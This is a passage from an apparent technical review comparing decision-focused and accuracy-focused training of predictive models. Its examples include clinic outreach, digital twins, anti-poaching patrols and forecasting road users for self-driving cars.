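The methods described so far assume that the training data contain the true cost of every option, but data about people rarely do. The clinic knows whether a patient attended after a call, but not whether the same patient would have attended without one. A maternal health programme that can phone only some of the mothers it serves has the same problem.

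If the clinic knows how likely it was to make each past choice, it can estimate how well a new rule would have done. For example, if it used to phone a certain kind of patient 20% of the time and the new rule would phone them 60% of the time, it can count each recorded call to such a patient three times and average the outcomes. If the new rule's probabilities change smoothly with the model's predictions, this estimate does too, so the program can train on it. The method works badly for actions that were rare in the past. If the clinic phoned some kind of patient only 1% of the time, a single call might count 100 times, and a few lucky outcomes could determine what the model learns. The estimate is also biased if staff chose whom to phone for reasons missing from the records.

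*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) uses fitted Q-evaluation for decisions that unfold over time. This method trains a function to estimate the total future reward from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. The training target for each recorded step is the reward that followed plus the function's discounted estimate for the next state.

Amad and van der Schaar use these estimates to train digital twins, simulated copies of real systems such as patients, which let users compare policies before trying them. They prove that if no model in the class matches the real system, the most accurate one will rank some set of policies wrongly for some goal. They don't show how often this happens for goals that people have, but one of their examples shows how it can happen. In it, an action a changes the outcome by a − a³, so small positive actions help and large ones hurt. The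 data cover actions from −1.5 to 1.5, and the twin can only fit a straight line. The large actions affect the fit most, so the line has a slope of about −0.35. The policies being compared take actions of −0.58, 0 and 0.58. Among these, higher actions are better, so the most accurate line ranks the policies in reverse order. Training on the ranking instead produces a line that slopes upwards, which fits the full data worse but ranks the policies correctly.

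Their method, DT², minimises a weighted sum of the usual prediction error and a ranking loss:

Ranking loss = 1 − average over pairs of policies of tanh(Δ/α) × tanh(Δ̂/α)

Here Δ is the difference in value between two policies according to fitted Q-evaluation, Δ̂ is the difference according to the twin, and α controls the smoothing. Since tanh ranges from −1 to 1, the product is close to 1 when both differences are large and have the same sign. If two policies are about equally good, Δ is close to 0 and the pair hardly affects training. To avoid long simulations, the twin simulates a limited number of steps and uses the fitted estimate for the rest.

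Across six simulated control tasks and five types of neural network, DT² cut the average regret of the chosen policy from 4.08 to 1.88 but raised the average squared error from 1.21 to 1.41. These networks may have been flexible enough to represent the true system, so the benefit may extend beyond models that are clearly too simple. In a cancer treatment simulator, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, and squared error rose by only about 2%.

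Choosing policies directly from fitted Q-evaluation's estimates gave lower regret than the best DT² twin in three of the six tasks, including zero regret in the task where the twin did worst. DT² did better in the other three. Someone who only wants to pick a policy could often skip the twin. Amad and van der Schaar argue for keeping it because clinicians can inspect a simulated course of treatment and reject one that looks impossible, which they cannot do with a single number. Every test used a simulator as the real system, so the results do not show how well the method works on real patients' records.

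### When two-stage learning does better

The strongest theoretical case against training on decisions applies when the model can fit the true relationship. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) illustrates it with a problem in which the cost of acting rises linearly with a feature, and the right decision switches where the cost crosses zero. The model has the correct slope and estimates only the switching point. Regret is half the square of the error in that point.

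Two-stage learning estimates the switching point from the average gap between the costs and the feature. It uses the size of every observed cost, and its expected regret with n examples is σ²/(2n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Decision-focused learning searches for the switching point that would have given the lowest total cost in the data. It cannot distinguish two switching points if no example lies between them, because both lead to the same decisions. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 examples, its regret fell roughly as n^(−2/3). At these rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes 10 times as much data with two-stage learning and about 32 times as much with decision-focused learning.

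Hu and colleagues prove that the same gap can appear in any problem with linear costs and constraints. If they assume only that the model class contains the truth, they can guarantee that regret falls as 1/√n for both methods, but no faster. Two-stage learning does better when near-ties between decisions are uncommon, because a roughly correct prediction is then usually enough to identify the best decision. They also find that decision-focused learning helps simple models that cannot fit the data well.

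Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reach a similar conclusion for smooth, non-linear costs, such as those of stocking a shop. They compare two-stage learning by maximum likelihood, decision-focused learning, and a method with no model of the outcomes, which picks the decision that would have done best on past data. If the model class contains the truth and the dataset is large, two-stage learning is the least likely of the three to exceed any given level of regret, and the method without a model is the most likely.

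The reason is that regret near the best decision is roughly quadratic in the errors in the model's parameters, and with enough data no standard estimator has smaller errors than maximum likelihood. Regret falls as 1/n for all three methods, so they differ by constant factors.

When the model is misspecified, the order reverses. Decision-focused learning beats two-stage learning, and more data cannot close the gap. The method without a model does better still, because no wrong assumption constrains it. If the problem is simple enough, developers who distrust their model might therefore do best to choose actions directly from past data. This is often impractical when the decision depends on many features of each person or has to satisfy constraints.

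Models of people are always misspecified to some extent, but when a model is only slightly wrong and data are scarce, the extra random error from training on decisions may outweigh the benefit. Elmachtoub and Grigas tested this tradeoff by training linear models to predict travel costs on a small grid of roads. When the true relationship was linear or nearly so, least squares and SPO+ did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. As the true relationship became more curved, SPO+ generally did better. But with 5,000 examples, random forests, which are flexible models trained purely for accuracy, did about as well as SPO+, so with enough data, a better model class can be an alternative to a different training objective.

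*Misaligned by Design*, the chest X-ray study discussed earlier, gives a reason for caution that has little to do with the amount of data. Autor and colleagues distinguish between a loss function's effect on how a model uses what it has learned and its effect on what the model learns in the first place. The 99-to-1 weights make the model use its information correctly, but they weaken its learning because they push its forecasts closer together. The loss is lowest when the model reports 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia, 99.0% for one with a 50% chance and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance.

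For pneumonia, training without the weights and applying them only afterward lowered the average weighted loss from 0.805 to 0.749. Both loss functions were smooth and convex in the predictions, so the flat gradients that make regret hard to train on cannot explain the result. The effect on final classifications was smaller. The average score by the user's own standard rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for two of the three other chest conditions. Autor and colleagues note that the weights strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme, so weighted training might work better in tasks where a model quickly learns to separate the easy cases.

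### When the task or the data change

A model trained on one decision can fail badly at another. Suppose the clinic starts to count the staff time for a call as a cost of 0.20, and now has the option of phoning nobody. Neither call is worth making, since the true gains are 0.10 and 0.12. Prediction A correctly leads the clinic to phone nobody, while prediction B leads it to phone the second patient at a net loss of 0.08. Or suppose calls remain free and a third patient arrives, for whom another model correctly predicts a gain of 0.50. The clinic phones the third patient if it uses A, but if it uses B it phones the second instead and gains 0.38 less than it could have.

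Training on regret did not steer the model away from B, because only the order of the two predictions mattered in the original task. Retraining would solve the problem, but only if the developer notices the change and still has suitable data. With accurate probabilities or an omnipredictor, the developer would need only a new decision rule. Hu and colleagues mention that two-stage learning also lets people judge a prediction for themselves and decide how to use it. A clinician who saw B's forecast of a 0.60 gain would be badly misled.

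Developers can reduce this risk by training on a mixture of losses. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the SPO loss with squared error to keep predictions realistic, and DT² does something similar, with a weight of only 0.1 on the ranking loss in its main experiments. Amad and van der Schaar tested their cancer twins on 11 treatment policies not used in training. Average regret was 49.3 with DT², compared with 95.9 for ordinary training. This shows that the twin can handle new policies, but training and testing used the same fixed balance between shrinking the tumour and limiting side effects, so the test doesn't show whether the twin would still work if that balance changed.

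The information about a person can also be wrong when the decision is made. Patients may misreport whether they take their medicine, and data on income or health may be years old. Such errors matter more for a model that has learned to make only the distinctions its decisions require. Under SPO+, a predicted lead of 0.01 for the second patient is enough, and a small error in either patient's records could reverse that lead.

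Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, extend the SPO loss to deal with errors in the features. Their method trains a linear model against the worst such error within a limit the developer sets, using a convex substitute similar to SPO+. In tests on a network-flow problem, it led to better decisions than the standard method and made training more stable. They also derive necessary conditions for it to do better, which depend partly on the limit. A clinic would have to judge how unreliable its records are before setting the limit. The method would not protect it if the records were correct but patients had started to respond differently to calls.

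## Computer experiments on recorded choices

Computer experiments are the cheapest way to check whether training on decisions helps in practice. Researchers train several models on the same records, apply the same decision rule to each, and score the resulting decisions on data they held back. Only the training differs, so it must explain any difference in the results. But nobody carries out the decisions, so the researchers have to assume how people would have reacted to them. This matters mainly when the decision affects the behaviour.

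### Advertisements, citations and films

*Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) reports an early comparison of this kind on three tasks. In budget allocation, an advertiser picks a few of 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible, and the model predicts how likely each channel is to reach each customer. In matching, the model predicts citations from the words in scientific papers, and the decision rule pairs 50 papers with 50 others so that real citations link as many pairs as possible. In diverse recommendation, the model predicts which actors appear in a film from users' ratings, and the decision rule picks films that together feature as many actors as possible.

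Wilder and colleagues used both methods to train neural networks with one and two layers. They also trained a random forest, but only for accuracy, because their decision-focused method needs gradients that a forest doesn't provide. The table gives results for choosing ten channels or films, averaged over 30 random splits of the data.

| | Customers reached | Squared error × 10,000 (advertising) | Correct citation pairs | Actors covered | Log loss (films) |
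|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, decision-focused | 72.6 | 86.7 | 2.50 | 29.8 | 1.053 |
| Two layers, decision-focused | 67.6 | 171.2 | 6.15 | 26.3 | 1.004 |
| One layer, two-stage | 45.6 | 5.0 | 2.99 | 8.4 | 0.703 |
| Two layers, two-stage | 18.9 | 5.3 | 3.49 | 22.8 | 0.690 |
| Random forest, two-stage | 72.4 | 3.5 | 3.66 | 15.7 | 0.689 |
| Random decision | 18.9 | | 2.45 | 16.2 | |

In the advertising task, the two decision-focused networks had by far the worst squared error but reached at least 48% more customers than either of the two-stage networks, which were trained for accuracy. One two-stage network reached 46 customers and the other 19, no better than picking channels at random, even though their errors were almost the same. The random forest, however, had the lowest error of all and tied for the best decisions. Wilder and colleagues explain that they had generated the features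 from the true probabilities, so a flexible enough model could recover those probabilities almost perfectly.

The other two tasks used real data, in which the features were much less predictive of the answer. The two-layer decision-focused network found 68% more correct citation pairs than the random forest, although the two-layer network trained for accuracy had a better log loss. The one-layer decision-focused network did no better than chance, so the right training objective did not make up for a model that was too simple. In the film task, the random forest had the best log loss but covered no more actors than a random choice. Forecasting 50% for every film and actor would give a log loss of 0.693, so by this measure even the best model had learned almost nothing, and the decision-focused networks' large lead in this task was over weak competitors.

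Only the citation task predicts something that people did. Wilder and colleagues took the links between advertisers and search phrases from real bidding records, but drew the probabilities at random. The recommendation task uses cast lists, which don't record how anyone reacted to a recommendation. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the training method than about models of people.

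Wilder and colleagues also examined what the one-layer networks had learned in the advertising task. The decision-focused network's individual predictions looked nothing like the true values, but their totals for each channel followed the true totals closely (r² = 0.94). The predicted totals were much too high, at 13 or more for every channel when most true totals were below 1. The two-stage network got the low totals about right, which explains its better squared error, but it was worse at spotting the few channels with high totals. The decision depends on those few channels, while squared error averages over all 50,000 pairs of channel and customer. The inflated totals do no harm when the number of channels is fixed, but an advertiser who used them to judge whether a channel was worth its price would overpay.

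Later work supports this explanation. Shah and colleagues returned to the advertising task in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022) and got their best results with learned losses that can penalise errors adding up across one website's users. Ordinary decision-focused learning also varied more between runs than the best of their own methods. The citation task became a standard benchmark. Mandi and colleagues use a version adopted from Ferber and colleagues (2020), which requires minimum shares of pairs from the same field and from different fields. *PolyStepOR* (2026) still uses the task, but with only 22 groups of papers for training and 5 for testing, small differences in results mean little. In marketing, where companies have applied similar methods to customer budgets, *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust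 Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that training on the decision loss raises the risk of fitting noise in the data used for the optimisation.

### Patrols and poachers

Research on security games deals more directly with human behaviour. In these games, a defender such as a park ranger has too few patrols to guard every site. The defender commits to a random schedule that covers each site with some probability, and an attacker such as a poacher observes the schedule and picks a site. The human model is a response function, which gives the probability of an attack on each site for any schedule. A widely used form is:

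Probability of attacking site i ∝ exp(w·pᵢ + vᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that a patrol covers the site, and vᵢ is the site's attractiveness, which might depend on the number of animals or the distance to the park's edge. The weight w is negative and measures how strongly patrols deter attackers. One estimate of w, from people playing such a game, is −8.23. With that value, covering a site 70% of the time instead of 20% makes an attack there about 60 times less likely relative to an attack on a site whose coverage stays the same.

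*Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) used people's choices to test whether the model that best predicts attacks also produces the best patrols, as researchers had generally assumed. In an earlier experiment, where participants picked one of 24 targets, the more accurate of two models also gave the defender better results in 91% of comparisons. Ford and colleagues then recruited people online to find paths through small networks to targets with different rewards, and kept the data of the 394 who completed every round and passed attention checks. Accuracy was clearly a weak guide in these games, where greater accuracy correlated strongly with better results for the defender in only 22% to 24% of comparisons. These figures are not quite comparable with the 91%, because the more accurate of two models would also give better results half the time by chance, whereas a strong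 correlation across several models rarely arises by chance.

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, offer the explanation that accuracy scores cover only the patrols in the data, whereas the defender is looking for a new one. Suppose a ranger has always split one patrol evenly between sites A and B, and 80% of attacks hit A. Poachers ignore patrols in a model with w = 0 and strongly avoid them in a model with w = −8. Because equal coverage affects both sites alike, both models can predict the 80% exactly, and no accuracy score could separate them. If w is 0, the best plan is to guard A all the time, which should stop 80% of attacks. But if w is actually −8, nearly every poacher would respond to that plan by attacking B, and would succeed. The best plan would then be to guard A about 55% of the time, which would stop about 51% of attacks.

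Sinha and colleagues prove that a patrol planned with a learned model performs nearly as well as the best patrol if the data include many patrols similar to both. Nobody knows the best patrol in advance, so they recommend recording attacks against varied patrols instead of many attacks against a few. Even with such data, one part of the guaranteed limit on the defender's loss shrinks only with the cube root of the model's excess log loss, so halving that part requires cutting the excess to an eighth. Ford and colleagues' experiment supports the advice about variety. The share of comparisons in which accuracy was a good guide doubled when they trained the models on patrols that gave attackers 86 distinct options in total instead of 50, with about the same number of participants.

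The usual response function may also be wrong for real poachers. Sinha and colleagues tested it on records of 655 attacks in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda in 2012. A flexible model, assuming only that attacks change smoothly with patrols, had a prediction error of at most 2.15 in 99 out of 100 random tests, compared with 2.9 for the usual function. The usual function did better on a smaller, cleaner dataset from people recruited online. The park data have large gaps because rangers cannot patrol everywhere, and the study compared only predictions, so it is unclear whether the flexible model would have led to better patrols.

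### Training the attacker model on the defender's results

Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, trained the attacker model to maximise the defender's expected utility. This requires estimating how attackers would have responded to patrols that nobody tried. People don't always attack the best target, so repeated attacks against one patrol schedule reveal how attractive each target is relative to the others. Using a known value of w, the training program subtracts the effect of the patrols, then applies the formula to simulate the response to any other schedule. Estimating w still requires some variety in past patrols.

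Perrault and colleagues give an example with one patrol and three sites, worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to a perfectly rational attacker. The best schedule splits the patrol evenly between the two valuable sites. A model that estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leads to the same schedule despite its large errors. Estimates of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 are much more accurate, but they lead the defender to spend some time at the third site and to cover the attacked site 47% of the time instead of 50%. The loss is small, as expected with such small errors, but the less accurate model still leads to the better schedule.

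Perrault and colleagues tested their method on human data from an earlier experiment in which participants attacked one of 8 or 24 targets. The data covered 44 games of each size, with 30 to 45 recorded attacks per game. When they varied the number of attacks per game, their method improved the defender's utility by up to 28% with 8 targets and up to 66% with 24, compared with a two-stage model tuned for small datasets. The improvement was statistically significant for 24 targets and borderline for 8. Their method's log loss was 2% to 20% higher than the two-stage model's.

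These are the largest gains, and they came with little data. There were five attacks per training game for the 28% gain and one for the 66% gain. When Perrault and colleagues varied the number of training games instead, the relative gain with 24 targets peaked at two games, where the two-stage model barely beat assuming that all targets are equally attractive. With 8 targets and fewer than ten training games, the two-stage model did better. In simulations, it caught up as the number of games or attacks grew, and did better when each target had few features.

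On the human data, the two-stage model never caught up with the decision-focused model, even with all the available data. Perrault and colleagues suggest that people's choices depended on things the model didn't include, such as a target's position on the screen. This is misspecification, and the gap is consistent with Elmachtoub and colleagues' theorem that more data cannot remove the advantage of decision-focused learning in that case. The simulation results are harder to reconcile with theory, because the simulated attackers followed the assumed formula and Hu and colleagues found that two-stage learning needs less data when the model can fit the truth. A likely reason is that the standard simulation had only 250 recorded attacks but 100 features per target. No model could get close to the truth with so little data, so it mattered which errors remained.

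Perrault and colleagues found that their method made smaller errors on the targets that contributed most to the defender's expected utility, and larger errors on the others. The two-stage model's errors had no such pattern. They also tested whether their method did better because it handled uncertainty about the attacker better. If so, its advantage should have been larger when the two-stage model had a higher log loss, but it was larger when the log loss was lower.

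The comparison between the methods is fair, because both used the same data and the same formula for the attacker. The size of the gain is less certain, because no participant faced the new patrols. To score them, Perrault and colleagues estimated each target's attractiveness from the recorded attacks and used the formula, with w fixed at −8.23, to calculate where people would have attacked instead. If real people would switch targets differently than the formula predicts, the gain could shrink or disappear. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) points out that defenders usually have no idea which model of imperfect rationality best describes their opponents.

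### Forecasting what the attacker already knows

In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) study a defender who forecasts the value at stake in each place instead of the attacker's behaviour. For example, a ranger predicts where elephants are and plans patrols accordingly. Poachers, who already know where the elephants are, see the patrol schedule and choose the best place to attack.

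In one example, nine sites have true values of 1, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 1. A forecast of 1 for every site leads the ranger to patrol evenly. The poacher then attacks the middle site, which is worth 3, and the ranger's utility is −7/3. Another forecast gives the middle site a value of 9 and every other site 0. Its error is at least twice as large by any standard distance measure, but it leads the ranger to guard the middle site more than half the time. The poacher then attacks a site worth 1, and the ranger's utility is never below −1.

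Handina and colleagues also prove that a false forecast can beat a perfect one, which seems to contradict the rule that a model with no error has no regret. In their example, one player picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the opponent responds with a/2 + 1/4. With the true forecast, the first player settles on 0.5 and has a utility of 0.5. A false forecast that rules out numbers below 0.75 raises this to about 0.62, because it commits the player to a number that draws a more favourable response. This works only because the player ignores the opponent's response when choosing. The obvious remedy in such cases is better planning. A player who took the response into account would pick 1, for a utility of about 0.72. In security games, the defender does plan for the attacker's response, so no false forecast can beat the truth.

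The two experiments measured what was at stake using GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia and passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. In the elephant game, Handina and colleagues' best method, which alternates between training for accuracy and training on utility, raised the defender's average utility from −0.83 to −0.17, while the mean absolute error rose from 0.11 to 0.46. In the subway game, utility rose from −13.6 to −12.6, or about 8%, and the error rose from 0.41 to 0.74. A much simpler method was to train for accuracy but keep the version of the network with the best utility on held-out data. This reduced the defender's losses by 6% in the elephant game, where it barely affected accuracy, and by 3% in the subway game.

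In a separate set of simulated maps, training for accuracy sometimes worked best. When the animals gathered in two distant groups of unequal size, the defender mainly needed to know which group was larger, and the model trained for accuracy was best at identifying it.

All these tests used simulated attackers that knew the value of every site and always chose the best response, so a tiny change in the patrols could move every attack to another site. Real poachers know less and probably respond more gradually, which would make the defender's results less sensitive to small errors in the forecast.

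## Measuring forecasts of road users by their effect on the plan

Researchers who study self-driving cars have far more data on behaviour than those who study poaching, and they mostly agree on how to score forecasts against it. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between a road user's predicted and real positions, averaged over the forecast period. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between those positions at the end of the period.

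Suppose a pedestrian walks straight along the kerb. One forecast has her drifting steadily into the road, ending 1 metre from her real path, and another has her drifting the same distance towards the shops. Both have an FDE of 1 metre and an ADE of about 0.5 metres, but only the first makes the car brake unnecessarily. If she instead drifts 1 metre into the road when the forecast was that she would walk straight, the errors are the same, but the car may hit her.

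Log loss has a similar flaw. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues point out in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) that if pedestrians move independently, the total log loss is the sum of their separate losses. A pedestrian behind the car therefore counts as much as one in front of it.

### Several guesses and one recording

A recording shows only one of several plausible futures, as *MotionForesight* (2026) notes, so a reasonable forecast may not match it. Many benchmarks therefore let a model submit several paths, often six, and score only the closest. These best-of-K metrics, minADE and minFDE, don't penalise a model for predicting that a pedestrian might either wait or cross, but they also reward lucky guesses. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead averages the error over 20 sampled paths, because nobody can pick the best one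 in advance.

*LANet* (2025) describes two further measures used on Argoverse 2, a large driving dataset. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no guess ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint. Brier-minFDE adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, the endpoint error of the best guess, where p is the probability the model gave that guess. A perfect guess with a probability of 1% has a minFDE of 0 and a Brier-minFDE of 0.98.

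Scoring each road user separately also ignores how their futures fit together. "The car goes and the cross traffic yields" is a different forecast from "the car goes and so does the cross traffic", even if each vehicle's own forecast is unchanged. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, tested whether this matters by breaking the learned pairings between the car's futures and the traffic's. Each individual path and probability stayed the same, and so did the usual scores. Across 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes, breaking the pairings changed the planner's choice in 3.0% of route comparisons. When the planner gave more weight to futures that closely matched the plan it was considering, the figure was 8.1%. Wang could not establish whether the changed choices were better or worse.

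### Comparing the plans

A direct way to measure an error's effect is to run the planner twice, once on the model's output and once on the truth, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this for object detectors, which report where things are now, but the same comparison works for forecasts. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car would go, given the objects around it. Their metric, planning KL divergence (PKL), uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

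PKL = sum over future times t of KL(car's position at t given the true objects ‖ car's position at t given the detected objects)

Suppose the planner would drive on with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1, and that falsely detecting a car directly ahead reverses these probabilities. The divergence between the two distributions is then 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. Falsely detecting a car 30 metres behind would probably not change the plan, so it would add nothing to the divergence.

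Philion and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of detection errors that PKL and the dataset's standard score ranked in opposite orders. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers' choice of the more dangerous error matched PKL's ranking, although some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

PKL measures any change to the plan, even one that doesn't make it worse. If a car can pass a parked van equally well on either side, an error that makes it switch sides produces a large divergence but no regret. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) compares planning costs instead of plans. It gives cases in which errors greatly changed the costs the planner calculated but barely changed the car's behaviour, so these cases are more like near misses than failures.

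### Weighting errors by a planning cost

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that PKL depends on one neural planner, while most real systems use other kinds. If a score gets worse, developers also can't easily tell whether the detector or the planner is responsible. They argue that a better metric should distinguish harmless errors from catastrophic ones, reflect the task without depending on a particular planner, be practical to compute on large datasets, and be easy to interpret.

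Their own proposal replaces the planner with a cost function, which many different planners could minimise. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the lane centre, control effort and closeness to others. They choose the weights so that recorded human driving looks locally optimal, meaning that small changes to a driver's path would not lower its cost. The gradient of this cost with respect to a road user's predicted position shows how sensitive the plan is to that prediction. The planning-informed metric uses this sensitivity to weight any ordinary error:

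PI-Metric = average over road users a of f(a, |∇c|) × Metric(predicted path of a, true path of a)

Here c is the planning cost, and f turns sensitivities into weights. Ivanovic and Pavone illustrate the metric with a simulated car and another vehicle approaching it head-on. They use f = 1 + max(0, g − g_true), where g is the sensitivity at the forecast and g_true = 0.57 is the sensitivity at the true path.

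| | Forecast veers into the car's path | Forecast steers away |
|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Weight | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Weighted ADE | 0.100 | 0.075 |

They report a score 25% higher for the forecast that veers in, but their formula makes it one third higher. The other forecast's score is 25% lower than that one, which is where the figure comes from.

The more serious problem is that the formula gives extra weight to the forecast that veers in, which exaggerates the danger and would make the car swerve unnecessarily. The forecast that steers away understates the danger, which is the kind of mistake that causes collisions, but the max(0, ...) in the formula removes any extra penalty for it. If f used the absolute difference, the weights would be 1.33 and 1.36, and the forecast that steers away would score slightly worse.

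Gradients can also be misleading. McAllister and colleagues warn that sensitivity at a single predicted point may be a poor guide when the sensitivity varies a lot nearby. Ivanovic and Pavone's own cost function has this problem because it represents collision risk as a bell-shaped curve, which is flat at the top. So a forecast that puts another vehicle exactly where the car will be adds almost nothing to the sensitivity.

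On nuScenes, a set of 1,000 real driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, the learned cost reproduced human paths well, with a maximum error per scene of about 0.6 to 0.7 metres along each axis. But the learned weight on closeness to other road users' current positions was about 50 times the weight on closeness to their predicted positions, so this cost depends only weakly on forecasts. The experiments also didn't test whether forecasters with better planning-informed scores lead to better driving.

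### Using the plan in training

The same idea can guide training. Huang, Rosman and colleagues (2021), in *TIP* (short for task-informed prediction), add a task term to the usual loss:

Loss = accuracy loss + α × task loss

For each candidate plan, the program uses the forecasts to calculate a utility that rewards progress and distance from the other road user. A softmax then converts the utilities into probabilities, with higher probabilities for plans with higher utility. The task loss is the negative of the probability given to the plan that is actually best. Only the utility function needs to be differentiable, so the method also works with non-differentiable planners.

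Huang and colleagues tested this on interactive scenes from the Waymo Open Motion dataset. Each scene had three plans, which followed the recorded driver's path at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the driver's speed. They measured how well the forecasts identified the best plan, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. Task-informed training raised this score from 0.594 to 0.667. It made minFDE, the final position error of the best forecast, only 1.6% worse, but the final error across all forecasts, weighted by their probability, rose by 17%.

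They also trained a version for an altruistic planner, which values the other driver's progress instead of its own. Each version did best on the task it was trained for and worse than the accuracy-only model on the other. The version trained for the self-interested planner scored 0.586 on the altruistic task, compared with 0.616 for the accuracy-only model. As with the clinic whose phone calls began to take up staff time, a model trained for one set of priorities was less useful for another.

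McAllister and colleagues keep the ordinary log loss but weight each pedestrian's loss by how much the car's actions depend on that pedestrian. They replace one pedestrian's recorded path with paths sampled from the model, leave everyone else's unchanged, and run the planner on each version. The pedestrian's weight is the largest change in the car's controls. This method gives extra weight to both missed hazards and false alarms, and it needs no gradient from the planner.

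One study tested several objectives in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a road where pedestrians sometimes crossed in front of the car. "Control error" is the difference between the car's controls under the forecasts and under the true paths.

| Training objective | Collisions in 100 runs | ADE (metres) | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 11 | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| Control error only | 14 | 3.48 | 0.63 |
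| Log loss, weighted by the planner's gradient | 4 | 1.98 | 0.60 |
| Log loss, weighted by swapping paths | 1 | 2.14 | 0.55 |
| No training (samples from the true distribution) | 2 | 1.58 | 0.51 |

Swapping paths cut collisions from 11 to 1, a drop too large to put down to chance, with almost no change in ADE. The difference between 4 and 1 collisions could easily be chance. The gradient method also had a lower ADE than plain log loss, so better decisions did not always mean lower accuracy. Training on control error alone led to the most collisions and even to a higher control error than training on log loss. Autor and colleagues similarly found that building the user's priorities into training weakened what a model learned from chest X-rays.

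### Finding the failures that mattered

Regret can be used to search driving logs for the forecasting errors that did harm. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) calculates the regret of the plan the robot carried out in each recorded encounter. It replaces the model's prediction with what people really did, then recalculates the reward of every plan the robot could have chosen.

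Rewards are hard to compare between situations. In one simulated scene, a car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic. The regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, again with a softmax, and define generalised regret as the probability of the best plan minus that of the executed plan. This generalised regret is 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. The method also works for planners that have no reward function but can assign probabilities to plans.

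The conversion has a drawback, because probabilities must add up to 1. If a car crashed when 50 equally good plans would have avoided the crash, none of those plans could have a probability above 0.02, so the car's generalised regret would be at most 0.02. If only one plan would have avoided the crash, the regret could be close to 1. The score therefore depends on how many similar plans the designer lists.

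In 96 simulated driving scenarios, only 7 of the 20 with the highest regret were also among the 20 with the highest ADE. One scene had a high ADE mainly because the model kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes. Nakamura and colleagues also tested the monitor from *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022), which raises an alarm when the outcome is much worse than the planner estimated. It flagged every scenario, probably because the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that the planner's estimates were always wrong.

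Retraining the forecaster on 20 high-regret scenarios cut the collision cost in held-out high-regret scenarios by 65%, from 10.8 to 3.8, compared with 7.2 after retraining on 20 random scenarios. Average regret was 0.016 in both cases, and only three held-out scenarios had high regret, so the advantage of choosing high-regret scenarios is uncertain. Training on all 76 available scenarios lowered the collision cost further, to 1.2.

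Regret can also come from the planner. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) separates regret caused by having no good candidate plan from regret caused by picking the wrong candidate. Better forecasts can help with the second kind, but they can't help the planner pick a good plan it never proposed.

### Whose planner and whose costs

Any metric based on one planner also measures that planner's weaknesses. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) notes that PKL's planner lacks the car's route, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right. A single planner setting can also greatly affect the results. In Wang's experiment, changing only how the planner weighted futures more than doubled the share of changed choices.

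Scoring forecasts with a cost function avoids dependence on one planning algorithm, but someone still has to decide which driving outcomes to prioritize. Huang and colleagues call their utility function planner-agnostic, yet the forecaster they trained for one utility did worse than the neutral model on another. Cost functions learned from human drivers are also a problem if the car is designed to drive differently. McAllister and colleagues argue that using the car's own controller gives better results on the road, which seems right for a company improving one car. A public benchmark has no such controller, and would do better to report results under several planners and cost functions to show whether the ranking of forecasters changes.

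Some methods use neither. *STRAP* (2025) increases the training loss in scenes it rates as risky, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights a detection error by the effort of the evasive manoeuvre it causes. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the penalty for large errors regardless of their direction, so it would penalise the drift into the road and the drift towards the shops alike.

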